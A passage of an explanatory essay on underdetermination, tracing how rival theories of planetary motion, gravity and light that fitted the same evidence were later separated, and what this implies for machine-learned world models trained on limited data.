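# How often empirically equivalent scientific theories later came apart, and what that says about learned world models

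## What does it mean for two theories to fit the same evidence?

Scientists judge a theory largely by how well it fits the evidence, but more than one theory can fit the same evidence. Astronomers once predicted the positions of the planets about equally well from a model with the Earth at the centre and from one with the Sun there. Physicists argued for generations over whether light consists of particles or waves, while the observations left both options open. *Underdetermination in Science*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, gives both as standard examples of underdetermination, where the evidence does not settle which of several theories to believe. Scientists later found evidence that fitted one theory and not the other for some such pairs, but not for all of them. The same problem arises in machine learning, where engineers train a model to fit data and then often rely on it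 in conditions the data did not cover.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a small example. Suppose we know only that someone spent $10 on apples and oranges, and that apples cost $1 each and oranges $2. This evidence rules out six oranges, but it does not determine whether the person bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or another combination that costs $10.

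A case is interesting only if the rivals also conflict, so that they cannot both be true. A theory that gives temperatures in Celsius and one that gives them in Fahrenheit differ only in notation. *Underdetermination in Science* warns that this is sometimes hard to judge, because a clever translation may show that an apparent disagreement is only two ways of writing one theory. No evidence can ever favour one notation over the other, so counting such pairs would inflate the number of rivals that remained empirically equivalent.

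### Fitting so far, and fitting for ever

Two theories can fit the same evidence in two senses, which the philosopher of science John Worrall has urged his colleagues to keep separate. They are data-equivalent if both fit all the evidence gathered so far, to the precision reached so far. They are empirically equivalent if they agree on every observation that anyone could ever make. A historian can establish data equivalence from the record, but empirical equivalence has to be argued from the content of the theories, because it covers observations that mostly haven't been made. For example, Bas van Fraassen pointed out that Newton's laws predict the same motions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at constant velocity.

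Underdetermination can be divided in the same way. Lawrence Sklar called it transient when the rivals differ over something nobody has yet observed, so that later evidence can settle the matter; it is permanent when no evidence can. *Underdetermination in Classic and Modern Tests of General Relativity* (2023) uses "weak" and "strong" for the same distinction.

Philosophers disagree about how common permanent empirical equivalence is. *The underdetermination of theory by data* quotes W. V. O. Quine's view that physical theories can contradict each other and still be "compatible with all possible data even in the broadest sense". Mathematics seems to support him, since infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. But scientists rarely choose theories by drawing curves through points, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and the convincing examples of empirical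 equivalence all come from highly mathematical theories. *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology* (2025) reports an argument for doubting the examples themselves, which is that if a short proof shows that two theories agree on every possible observation, they may be one theory in two formulations.

### Agreement over a range and to a precision

Two theories can agree closely under some conditions and disagree badly under others. For example, Newton's mechanics and Einstein's special relativity give nearly the same kinetic energy for a slow body but very different values for one near the speed of light. For a body of mass m moving at a fraction β of the speed of light c, the kinetic energy in units of mc² is β²/2 in Newton's mechanics and γ − 1 in special relativity, where γ = 1/√(1 − β²).

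| Speed (share of light speed) | Newton: β²/2 | Einstein: γ − 1 | Einstein's figure is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000500000 | 0.0000500038 | 0.0075% |
| 10% | 0.005000 | 0.005038 | 0.76% |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.155 | 24% |
| 90% | 0.405 | 1.294 | 220% |
| 99% | 0.490 | 6.089 | 1,140% |

At 90% of light speed Einstein's figure is about 3.2 times Newton's. The reason for the pattern shows when one writes Einstein's formula as a series:

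γ − 1 = β²/2 + 3β⁴/8 + 5β⁶/16 + …

Newton's formula is the first term. At low speeds the other terms are tiny, and the relative gap between the two formulas is about 3β²/4. For a body moving at the Earth's orbital speed, about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, the gap is less than one part in a hundred million.

Precision matters as well as speed. A physicist who can measure energy to 1% can tell the two formulas apart only above about 11.5% of light speed. With instruments accurate to one part in a million, that threshold falls to about 0.12%. So a statement that two theories "fit the same data" is incomplete unless it gives the range and the precision. Two theories can also fit the same data before anyone has thought of one of them. Through the eighteenth century and most of the nineteenth, nobody had proposed the second formula, though it would have fitted the measurements of the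 time just as well. Kyle Stanford calls such a theory an unconceived alternative.

Limited precision also produces a case between transient and permanent underdetermination. Several theories in particle physics and gravitation assume a massless particle, and each has a counterpart in which that particle has a very small mass. *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology* describes the predictions of such pairs as arbitrarily close. If the mass is large enough, an experiment may detect it. If it is exactly zero, experiments can only set an upper limit, and some smaller mass will always fit the evidence. The two theories are not empirically equivalent, because their predictions differ, but the choice between them could stay open forever.

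### Testing in groups

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, argued in a 1906 book that physicists cannot derive a prediction from a theory alone. They also need auxiliary assumptions, which are further beliefs about such things as the instruments and the surroundings. For example, someone testing the two energy formulas on fast electrons would rely on a theory of the device that times them, a theory of the target that absorbs their energy, and the belief that few electrons get lost on the way. If the energy came out at three times Newton's figure, the experimenter could logically reject either Newton's formula or the theory of the target. Duhem wrote that a failed prediction shows that at least one of the theories and assumptions used is wrong, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us".

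The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with two episodes from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth planet would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, they tried the same approach and proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Vulcan did not exist and Newton's theory was at fault, so the success with Uranus had not shown them where the error lay with Mercury.

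Duhem concluded that there are no crucial experiments, meaning single tests that conclusively refute one theory and thereby prove its rival. His example was Léon Foucault's comparison of the speed of light in air and in water, which was widely thought to have refuted the particle theory. Duhem thought it refuted the combination of the particle theory and its supporters' other assumptions, and that physicists could have built another particle theory to fit the result. He added that even refuting one theory would not prove the other, because nobody can be sure of having listed all the possibilities.

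This argument is logically hard to fault, but how much it hampers working scientists varies by field. In *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences*, Spescha (2026) points out that laboratory scientists build an apparatus step by step, so they can test many of the auxiliary assumptions as they add them and check them again after a surprising result. Researchers who analyse social data have a harder time because too many ways of collecting and processing the data look equally reasonable, and estimates vary so much between studies that a stable numerical conflict with a theory seldom appears. If Spescha is right, we would expect evidence to distinguish rival theories more readily in physics than in economics, whatever the merits of the theories.

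### Why a verdict of equivalence has a date

In 1991, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin used Duhem's point to argue against the belief that every successful theory has an empirically equivalent rival, and that evidence therefore never settles the choice of theory. Singh's seminar handout *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination* (2022) lays out their argument and its example of continental drift, the theory that every region of the Earth's surface once lay at a quite different latitude and longitude.

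Laudan and Leplin start from the fact that what people can observe depends on their instruments and on what they already know, so a consequence that nobody could check in one century may be routine to check in the next. They add Duhem's premise that a theory usually yields observable predictions only with the help of auxiliary assumptions. For example, continental drift alone implies nothing about magnetism. Combined with the assumption that iron-bearing rock keeps the direction of the Earth's magnetic field from when it formed, drift implies that the magnetism of old rocks should now point away from the pole. Their remaining premise is that scientists give up some auxiliary assumptions and acquire new ones. Before anyone knew about magnetism in rocks, the drift theory and a theory of fixed continents yielded no conflicting predictions about it, but afterwards they did.

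The set of a theory's observable consequences therefore grows and shrinks. Two theories may share all of them given the instruments and background knowledge of one period, but not those of a later one. Acuña, in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*, calls this kind of equivalence "time-indexed". It is stronger than data equivalence, because it covers every observation people could make with present means, including those they have not yet made, but weaker than empirical equivalence, which covers observations by any means at all.

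Singh notices a tension between two conclusions in the argument. One is that genuinely equivalent rivals do not exist. The other is that they exist, but any verdict of equivalence is open to revision. The premises support only the second, weaker conclusion. They do not imply that the verdict on a given pair will be revised, or how soon.

Laudan and Leplin also argued that theories sharing all their observable consequences may still deserve unequal belief, because evidence can support a claim without being a consequence of it. Continental drift implies that the climate of each region has changed and, with the right auxiliary assumption, that old rocks have odd magnetism. Observing this magnetism supports drift, and through drift it supports the claim about climate, although the claim about climate implies nothing about magnetism. A consequence of a claim can also be true without supporting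 the claim. If someone holds that reading scripture brings on puberty in boys, has a thousand boys read it from the age of seven, and finds nine years later that all have reached puberty, the result is what the hypothesis predicted but doesn't support it.

One standard reply counts the auxiliary assumptions as part of the theories, so that the comparison is between whole systems of belief about the world, and the old problem returns at that larger scale. Another reply is simpler and probably stronger. It grants that any particular equivalence may lapse, but holds that a theory is still in doubt if it always has some equivalent rival, even a different one each time, because ruling out one rival then gives little reason to believe the theory.

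Philosophers disagree about whether a theory always has a rival that fits the same evidence. Philip Kitcher, like most philosophers of science, sees no need to worry about a rival until someone produces one. Stanford answers that the historical record gives reason to expect rivals nobody has yet thought of. *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice* (Acuña and Dieks, 2013) takes a middle position, which fits the argument best. It holds that Laudan and Leplin have not refuted the problem of underdetermination, but have shown that scientists have tools that may solve it. That makes underdetermination an ordinary scientific problem and leaves open how often the tools work. Answering that would require a base rate, the share of data-equivalent pairs that new evidence later distinguished, which logic alone cannot supply.

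### Trained models as theories that fit the data so far

A world model represents the state of some part of the world and how it changes, and can be used to make predictions. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) criticizes the loose use of the term. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) applies it to any learned or partly learned model that predicts how a machine's surroundings may evolve, while *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) also requires the model to predict how the future changes with the robot's actions, so generating plausible video is not enough. A model's training regime is the range of conditions covered by its training data.

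Training resembles choosing a theory to fit known facts. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) borrows an image from the philosopher Roger White, who compared theorising to taking a theory off the shelf of an ideal library. The design of a neural network fixes the library, which holds every possible setting of the network's adjustable numbers, and training selects one setting because it fits the data. That setting determines an output for each input, much as a theory with its auxiliary assumptions entails a result. White also distinguished predicting a fact from accommodating it, which a theory does if someone constructed it to entail that fact. A correct answer on a training example is accommodation. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that most correct answers on new inputs are also closer to accommodation, because the new inputs share the patterns that training selected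 the model to fit. On that view, a high score on new data from the training regime is closer to fitting the evidence so far than to making a risky prediction that came true.

A model can usually fit the same data about equally well with many different parameter settings. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) stresses that good predictive performance does not guarantee a unique learned function. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise with a definition close to data equivalence. Two processes are equivalent on a training window if the root-mean-square gap between them there is no more than some tolerance ε. For example, a sine wave and a certain ninth-degree polynomial differ by under 1.1% between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is zero and the polynomial is near 800.

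More data from inside the window may not help much. Aguilar and colleagues prove that with n observations, each with random error of typical size σ, no test can guarantee picking the right process with a probability above Φ(ε√n/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap ε is a hundredth of σ, a hundred observations allow at most 52%, barely better than a coin toss, and ten thousand allow at most 69%. Data from just outside the window can help more. If the two processes separate at a rate of at least r beyond the edge, the typical gap reaches ε within a strip of width √3ε/r and keeps growing as the strip widens.

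When several theories fit the observed data equally well, something other than those data has to select among them. In a learning system, part of this is inductive bias, the kinds of function the system tends to settle on when the data allow many. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) infer a model's world model from how it extrapolates from a little information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends describing the whole set of solutions that fit, then asking what further evidence would narrow it, such as data from changed conditions or from an intervention, in which someone sets a quantity instead of only observing it.

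## What separated rival accounts of the planets and of gravity?

The Sun appears to move along its yearly path a little faster in some seasons than in others, and Greek astronomers had two models of this. In the eccentric model, the Sun moves at a steady speed around a circle whose centre lies some distance from the Earth. In the epicyclic model, the Sun moves around a small circle, the epicycle, while the centre of that circle moves around a larger one centred on the Earth. With the right sizes and speeds, the two models give exactly the same path. Let d be a fixed arrow from the Earth to the off-centre point, and let R(t) be an arrow of constant length that turns steadily with time t. The Sun's position relative to the Earth is then

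d + R(t) = R(t) + d

The left side is the eccentric model, in which the path runs from the Earth to the centre of the off-centre circle, then out along that circle's radius. The right side is the epicyclic model, in which the path runs out along the radius of the large circle, then along the radius of the epicycle. The epicycle's radius must keep pointing in the same direction as it travels.

*From Aristarchus to Diophantus*, a history of Greek mathematics, suggests that astronomers arrived at the two models independently and only later noticed that they had the same effect. Jones calls them "kinematically identical, not just indistinguishable to the senses" in *Limits of observation and pseudoempirical arguments in Ptolemy's Harmonics and Almagest*. Ptolemy, who wrote the standard Greek treatise on astronomy around AD 150, therefore could not choose between them by observation, so he appealed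 to simplicity.

The two models give the same positions for the Sun and differ only as claims about what physically carries it, so no record of its position could decide between them. Astronomers never separated the two, and in the seventeenth century they dropped both in favour of Johannes Kepler's ellipses. Even that change needed good data, because for the Sun the best off-centre circle and Kepler's ellipse differ by less than 1 arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree; the full Moon is about 30 arcminutes wide). According to *From Eudoxus to Einstein*, Hipparchus worked out from the lengths of the seasons that the off-centre distance was 1/24 of the circle's radius, and a model of this kind with accurate numbers has errors too small for the naked eye to detect.

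### Why Venus ruled out Ptolemy but not Tycho

By 1600 astronomers had three rival arrangements of the planets. Ptolemy put the Earth at rest in the centre and gave each planet its own epicycle. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus had the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. In 1588 Tycho Brahe kept the Earth at rest, with the Sun circling it and the planets circling the Sun.

The same arrows show why all three could fit the naked-eye record. Let S be the arrow from the Earth to the Sun and P the arrow from the Sun to a planet. Leaving aside refinements such as off-centre circles, the planet's position relative to the Earth is:

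- S + P for Copernicus, where S changes because the Earth moves
- S + P for Tycho, where S changes because the Sun moves
- k(S + P) for Ptolemy, where k is a positive number that can differ from planet to planet

For Venus, kS is the radius of Ptolemy's large circle and kP is the radius of the epicycle. For an outer planet such as Mars, they swap roles. The naked eye sees only the direction of a planet, and multiplying an arrow by k does not change its direction, so Ptolemy could not work out from measurements of position how far away Venus was compared with the Sun. He reported that the oldest astronomers put Venus and Mercury below the Sun, and that some later ones put them above it because nobody had seen either planet cross the Sun's face. He thought this argument uncertain and kept Venus below the Sun.

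The telescope gave astronomers evidence about k, because the part of Venus that looks bright depends on where the planet is relative to the Sun. Museo Galileo's *Phases of Venus* explains that in Ptolemy's arrangement Venus always lies between the Earth and the Sun, so it would turn its dark side towards us at the nearest and farthest points of its epicycle and show at best a thin sickle in between. Galileo began observing Venus in 1610 and saw it go from a thin crescent to a full disc and back. According to the University of Oxford, he published this in 1613, and the crescent looked far larger than the full disc.

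Ptolemy's model could also explain Venus's change in size, since his epicycle brings the planet about six times nearer at its closest point than at its farthest. It could not explain the full disc, because Venus looks full only from beyond the Sun and Ptolemy placed it on the near side. Moving the whole epicycle beyond the Sun would have produced the full disc but lost the crescent. Venus can show both only if it goes around the Sun, as it does in the models of Copernicus and Tycho. UNLV's *Venus Phases in Ptolemaic and Copernican systems* concludes that the phases refuted Ptolemy on Venus but did not prove Copernicus right.

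### What the stars showed about the Earth

Copernicus and Tycho agreed on every distance between the Earth, the Sun and the planets, so more observations of the planets' positions could not decide between them. But if the Earth moves around the Sun, as Copernicus held, a nearby star should shift slightly against more distant ones over the year, an effect called parallax. Tycho could measure positions to about 1 arcminute and found no parallax. A defender of Copernicus could reply only with the auxiliary assumption that the stars were more than 3,400 times as far away as the Sun.

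James Bradley was looking for parallax when he instead discovered the aberration of starlight, which he published in 1729. A telescope moves with the Earth while light travels down it, so the observer has to tilt it slightly forward to keep the star in view. In radians, the tilt is roughly the Earth's speed divided by the speed of light, or 29.8/299,792. That is 20.5 arcseconds, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. The Earth's direction of motion turns through a full circle each year, so a star at right angles to the plane of the Earth's orbit appears to trace a circle of that radius.

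Friedrich Bessel measured the parallax of the star 61 Cygni in 1838. The angle was about 0.31 arcseconds, roughly the width of a 2-centimetre coin seen from 13 kilometres. This put the star about 660,000 times as far away as the Sun, so the auxiliary assumption that the stars were very distant had been right by a wide margin.

Neither result strictly refutes a resting Earth, because every star could really move around a small loop once a year, in step with the Sun. But each star's motion would then be unexplained, while a moving Earth accounts for all of them. Newton's theory of gravity had by then given a separate reason to prefer Copernicus. In that theory two bodies circle their common centre of mass, and the Sun has about 333,000 times the mass of the Earth, so this point lies only about 450 kilometres from the Sun's centre.

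### A planet that was there

Smith's *Closing the Loop* lists seven rival ways of calculating the planets' orbits that Newton knew of in 1680, all accurate to about 5 arcminutes. All seven used ellipses and differed mainly over how a planet's speed varies along its orbit. The ellipses are hard to tell from circles. The long and short axes differ by 2% for Mercury and by less than half a percent for Mars, whose orbit barely bows when drawn on a sheet of letter paper, according to *Kepler, Galileo and the birth of modern astronomy*. Newton concluded that none of the seven gave the true motions, because every planet also pulls on the others.

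By the end of the nineteenth century, astronomers using Newton's theory could predict the positions of planets to within 2 or 3 arcseconds. For most of the time since Newton, though, some calculation had disagreed with observation, for varying reasons. In the 1740s Alexis Clairaut could account for less than half the observed motion of the Moon's apogee, the farthest point of its orbit, and he proposed adding a term in 1/r⁴ to the law of gravity. He then found that he had stopped his calculation too early, and that further terms in it accounted for the rest of the motion. Another discrepancy in the Moon's motion arose because astronomers kept time by the Earth's rotation, which fluctuates. Harold Spencer Jones showed this in 1939, when he found that the same discrepancy appeared in the motions of Mercury, Venus and the Sun, in proportion to their speeds.

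Uranus began to stray from its calculated path around 1820. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, quote Urbain Le Verrier's list of proposed explanations, which included resistance from an ether, a large satellite, an unknown planet, and the law of gravity holding less exactly so far from the Sun. Le Verrier settled on the unknown planet. Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune on 23 September 1846, within one degree of the place he had calculated, according to *The History of Astrometry* (2012).

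The success was partly luck. Smith points out that the drift of Uranus did not determine both the new planet's mass and its distance. Le Verrier and John Couch Adams, who had independently made a similar calculation, both gave Neptune far too much mass and a clearly elongated orbit, though its real orbit is almost circular. They got the direction right mostly because the observations happened to span the years around 1821, when Uranus passed Neptune and the pull between them was strongest. Evidence other than the drift settled the matter. Neptune appeared as a disc through the telescope, earlier astronomers had recorded it as a star, and it had a detectable effect on Saturn.

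### A planet that was not

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse whose perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. In 1859 Le Verrier announced that the perihelion moved about 38 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted. He used records of transits, when Mercury crosses the face of the Sun and astronomers can measure its position unusually precisely. In 1882 Simon Newcomb added six later transits and raised the figure to 43 arcseconds.

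Nobody sees a perihelion move, so the anomaly is what remains after subtracting several much larger effects. Berche and Medina give the twentieth-century figures of the astronomer G. M. Clemence:

| Source of the advance | Arcseconds per century |
|---|---|
| Slow wobble of the Earth's axis | 5,025.6 |
| Pull of Venus | 277.9 |
| Pull of Jupiter | 153.6 |
| Pull of the Earth | 90.0 |
| Pull of Saturn, Mars, Uranus and Neptune | 10.0 |
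| Flattening of the Sun | 0.01 |
| Sum | 5,557.2 |
| Observed | 5,599.7 |
| Unexplained | 42.6 ± 0.9 |

Smith calculates that the anomaly of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's perihelion corresponds to a change of only about 8.9 arcseconds per century in the planet's measured position during transits. The anomaly still stood out, because Newcomb estimated it at 29 times its probable error, while the three other discrepancies he found among the inner planets were only two or three times theirs.

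Le Verrier's explanation was that a planet, Vulcan, or a belt of small bodies lay inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor, Lescarbault, then reported seeing a planet cross the Sun in 1859. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) describes how Le Verrier examined the doctor's instruments in detail and accepted the report. Two astronomers, Watson and Swift, thought they had seen such a planet in 1878, but others could not confirm any of the sightings.

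*Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) shows that the reported planet Vulcan, with 1/17 of Mercury's mass, could not have produced the anomaly on any realistic orbit. A planet able to produce it would need about 1.6 times Mercury's mass and would look about as large as Mercury, so people might have noticed it in antiquity.

Other forms of hidden mass failed too. Newcomb ruled out a bulge at the Sun's equator because one large enough to explain the anomaly would have shown in measurements of the Sun's outline. Norton (2021), in *The Uniqueness of Domain-Specific Inductive Logics*, adds that the cloud of dust around the Sun also failed as an explanation. More generally, mass close to Mercury would also pull on the other planets, and their orbits allowed for little extra mass.

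### Hall's exponent

The remaining option within the old framework was to change the law of gravity slightly. Asaph Hall, the American astronomer who had discovered the moons of Mars, tried this in 1894. Hall, in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury*, used a theorem of Joseph Bertrand about bodies moving on nearly circular orbits under a force that depends only on distance. If the force falls off as 1/r^(2+δ), the angle between the nearest and farthest points of the orbit is

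180°/√(1 − δ)

With δ = 0 this is exactly 180° and the perihelion stays still. With a small positive δ, the perihelion advances by about 180° × δ in each orbit. Hall found that δ = 0.00000016 was enough, which makes the exponent 2.00000016 instead of 2. That gives 0.104 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century.

Newcomb adopted the correction from this exponent for all four inner planets in his tables, and Smith's comparison shows that for Venus, the Earth and Mars it lay within Newcomb's margins of error. So poor results for the other planets do not seem to be why astronomers gave the exponent up, although Berche and Medina say they were, and Norton says much the same. The exponent does spoil those results on modern figures.

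The Moon gave a more sensitive test. It completes about 1,337 orbits in a century, so Hall's exponent would add about 140 arcseconds per century to the motion of its perigee, the nearest point of its orbit. Observers had measured that motion to about one part in 500,000, or 30 arcseconds per century, but the theory of the Moon was not yet accurate enough to make use of this precision. Ernest Brown spent years improving the theory, and by 1903 he could announce that the Moon's motion ruled out a change to the exponent anywhere near as large as Hall's.

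### Forty-three arcseconds from general relativity

Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity replaces Newton's force with a curvature of space and time. For a planet circling the Sun, the difference comes down to one small extra term. Let φ be the angle the planet has travelled, r its distance from the Sun and u = 1/r. Newton's equation for the orbit is

d²u/dφ² + u = 1/p, with p = a(1 − e²)

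where a is half the length of the ellipse and e its eccentricity, a measure of how elongated it is. The solution, u = (1 + e cos φ)/p, is an ellipse that closes on itself. General relativity adds a term:

d²u/dφ² + u = 1/p + 3GMu²/c²

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun and c the speed of light. Because the new term is tiny, one can put Newton's solution into it as an approximation. It then contains a part proportional to cos φ, which acts like a push in time with the orbit, so its effect builds up from one orbit to the next. To first order the solution becomes

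u = [1 + e cos((1 − ε)φ)]/p, with ε = 3GM/(c²p)

The planet is nearest the Sun again when (1 − ε)φ = 2π, which is slightly more than one full turn. The extra angle is about 2πε, so the perihelion advances in each orbit by

Δφ = 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²))

For the Sun, GM/c² is 1,477 metres. For Mercury, a is 57.91 million kilometres and e is 0.2056, so a(1 − e²) is 55.46 million kilometres. The formula gives

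Δφ = 18.85 × 1,477 m / (55.46 × 10⁹ m) = 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians = 0.1036 arcseconds

Over 415.2 orbits this adds up to 43.0 arcseconds. At Mercury's closest distance from the Sun, the shift is about 23 kilometres per orbit.

Einstein presented this result on 18 November 1915, when astronomers put the gap at 45 ± 5 arcseconds. In *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, Janssen and Renn (2021) describe how he and his friend Michele Besso tested a draft of the theory on the same problem in 1913. They first got 1,821 arcseconds because they had used a mass for the Sun that was ten times too large. The corrected answer was 18. Einstein kept working on the draft for two more years, and Janssen and Renn think that was reasonable, because explaining less than half of the anomaly was disappointing but did not refute the theory. He later gave the figure of 18 as one of his reasons for abandoning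 the draft.

Astronomers had known about the anomaly for decades, so general relativity did not predict it in the ordinary sense. But as Norton points out, the theory has no adjustable parameter and could not have fit any other value. Hall had chosen his exponent to produce 43 arcseconds, so the match was no evidence for that exponent.

Observations of the other planets can also distinguish the two proposals. Hall's correction adds the same angle per orbit for every planet, so the total per century depends only on how many orbits the planet completes. Einstein's correction per orbit is smaller for larger orbits. The table uses figures from Smith to compare both corrections, in arcseconds per century, with the advance that Newton's theory leaves unexplained.

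| Planet | Measured by 1895 | Hall's exponent | General relativity | Later optical measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.4 ± 2.1 | 43.37 | 42.98 | 43.11 ± 0.45 |
| Venus | 10.6 ± 36.5 | 16.98 | 8.61 | 8.4 ± 4.8 |
| Earth | 6.9 ± 7.8 | 10.45 | 3.84 | 5.0 ± 1.2 |
| Mars | 9.0 ± 3.8 | 5.55 | 1.35 | 1.36 |

Hall's exponent fitted the 1895 figures for all four planets, while general relativity would have missed the figure for Mars by twice the margin of error. Einstein noticed the poor match for the Earth and Mars in 1915. He suspected that astronomers had demonstrated the effect only for Mercury, but left it to them to decide. Later measurements support him. Radar ranging, which began in 1966, narrowed Mercury's figure to 43.1 ± 0.1.

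### What was new, and what survived

Observations with a new instrument, the telescope, ruled out Ptolemy's system 67 years after Copernicus published his own. Deciding between Copernicus and Tycho required more precise measurements. Errors had to fall from about 60 arcseconds to less than 20 to detect aberration, and to a fraction of an arcsecond to detect parallax. Bradley detected aberration 141 years after Tycho published his system, and Bessel measured parallax 250 years after. If we count instead from Aristarchus of Samos, who proposed a moving Earth in the third century BC, parallax took more than 2,000 years to detect, so any average waiting time depends heavily on the starting date.

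Precise transit records had shown the anomaly in Mercury's orbit by 1859, 56 years before general relativity explained it. In the meantime, astronomers had to choose between unseen matter and a changed law of gravity, and physicists face the same choice today with dark matter and modified gravity. Astronomers next tested general relativity in stronger gravity than exists anywhere on a planet's orbit. During the solar eclipse of 1919, they measured how far starlight bends as it passes close to the Sun.

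Much of each old theory still holds where its supporters had tested it. Ptolemy's predictions of the planets' directions in the sky were roughly right, and so were some of his proportions. His epicycle for Venus was 0.719 times the size of its large circle, and the modern ratio of Venus's distance from the Sun to the Earth's is 0.723. He was wrong about what lay at the centre and about how the distances of different planets compared, neither of which could be determined from naked-eye positions.

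Far more of Newton's theory survived the change to general relativity. The 43 arcseconds are what remains after subtracting about 532 that astronomers calculated from Newton's law, and that calculation still stands because general relativity changes it by less than anyone can measure. Smith argues that this was typical. Every cause that astronomers had used Newton's theory to identify, including Neptune, was still accepted after 1915 and had the same effects. Some of Newton's basic assumptions did not survive, such as the idea that one can always say whether two distant events happen at the same time.

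Smith also explains that two centuries of successful tests had not exposed the error because they came from the solar system, where gravity is unusually weak and almost constant in time. Nobody could have known then that this was a special case. The ratio 3GM/(c²r) gives the rough size of Einstein's correction relative to Newton's theory. It is about 0.00000008 for Mercury and 0.00000003 for the Earth, but about one half at the surface of a neutron star (a collapsed star with perhaps 1.4 times the Sun's mass and a radius of about 12 kilometres).

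## What separated rival accounts of light and electricity?

A ray of light bends when it passes from air into water. If the ray makes an angle i with the perpendicular to the surface in air and an angle r in water, then sin i / sin r is always about 4/3. A ray that arrives at 45°, for example, continues at 32°. By the end of the seventeenth century, physicists had two explanations of this rule. Isaac Newton took light to consist of tiny particles, while Christiaan Huygens and others took it to be a wave in the ether, an invisible medium they believed filled all space.

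In Newton's theory, as Samueli (2009) explains in *Foucault et la mesure de la vitesse de la lumière*, the water attracts a particle of light as it reaches the surface. The pull is at right angles to the surface, so it speeds the particle up in that direction but leaves its speed along the surface unchanged. That speed is v(air) sin i before the particle enters the water and v(water) sin r afterwards, so

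sin i / sin r = v(water) / v(air)

In the wave theory, the crests on the two sides of the surface have to stay joined. The point where a crest meets the surface runs along it at a speed of v(air)/sin i, judged from the air, and v(water)/sin r, judged from the water. These must be equal, so

sin i / sin r = v(air) / v(water)

Both theories therefore give a constant ratio, so measuring angles could not decide between them. But they predict different speeds. If the ratio is 4/3, light travels 4/3 as fast in water as in air according to the particle theory, and 3/4 as fast according to the wave theory. Light travels at 300,000 kilometres per second in air, so its speed in water would be either 400,000 or 225,000. Nobody could measure such speeds over a few metres until the middle of the nineteenth century.

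### A bright spot in a shadow

Other evidence came sooner. In 1818 the Académie des sciences in Paris considered a paper by Augustin Fresnel that used the wave theory to explain diffraction, the spreading of light around edges. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, favoured the particle theory. He worked out that if Fresnel's theory was right, the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot.

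Leconte (2017), in *Predictive success, partial truth and Duhemian realism*, sets out a simple proof that Fresnel gave afterwards. Divide the wave that passes around the disc into rings of equal area, chosen so that light from each ring travels half a wavelength farther to the centre of the shadow than light from the ring inside it. Light from neighbouring rings then arrives with crests on troughs and partly cancels. If the contributions of the rings are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and they shrink slowly, the total is

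a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄ + … ≈ a₁/2

because half of each later contribution cancels against the ring before it and half against the ring after it. Only half of the innermost ring's contribution remains. Taking the disc away changes which ring is innermost but hardly changes the sum, so the centre of the shadow should be about as bright as if there were no disc.

Supporters of the particle theory had modified it to deal with diffraction, but Leconte knows of no derivation of the spot from it. The spot is easy to miss, because computer simulations show that ripples of a tenth of a millimetre around the edge of the disc almost remove it. According to Physics World, two people had noticed it a century earlier but did not understand it. Their observation could not support the wave theory until someone had worked out that the theory required the spot.

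Historians disagree about how much the spot changed minds. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, credits it with breaking the tie between the two theories. The Académie des sciences reports that some historians, drawing on John Worrall, think later writers embellished the story. They say Poisson admired Fresnel's mathematics but wasn't convinced that Newton was wrong, and that supporters of particles remained active for years. Their account seems more likely, since Fresnel's theory won support through many results, including his explanations of double refraction and polarization.

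*Waves, Particles, Independent Tests and the Limits of Inductivism* describes two accounts of why the wave theory of light won. In Larry Laudan's account, it made surprising predictions that the particle theory could not match, and it explained more with fewer special adjustments. In Peter Achinstein's, the wave theory's supporters showed that the particle theory was extremely improbable, so the wave theory was probably true. This second kind of argument works only if one of the two theories is true.

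### The speed of light in water

In 1838 Arago proposed to compare the speeds of light in air and water. Two flashes, one above the other, would travel to a spinning mirror, one through air and the other through a tube of water. The mirror would turn slightly between the two arrivals, so the upper image would appear to one side of the lower. In his doctoral thesis of 1853, *Sur les vitesses relatives de la lumière dans l'air et dans l'eau*, Foucault quotes Arago as saying that light was "a body" if the upper image appeared on one side and "an undulation" if it appeared on the other.

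Light crossing 14 metres of water should arrive about 12 billionths of a second earlier than light crossing the same distance of air if it consists of Newton's particles, and about 16 billionths later if it is a wave. Arago calculated that a mirror turning 1,000 times a second would separate the two images by about half a minute of arc, which an observer with a telescope could see. But nobody could predict where the mirror would be pointing when the flashes arrived, so he would have needed many observers with telescopes around it, waiting for a flash to reflect towards one of them.

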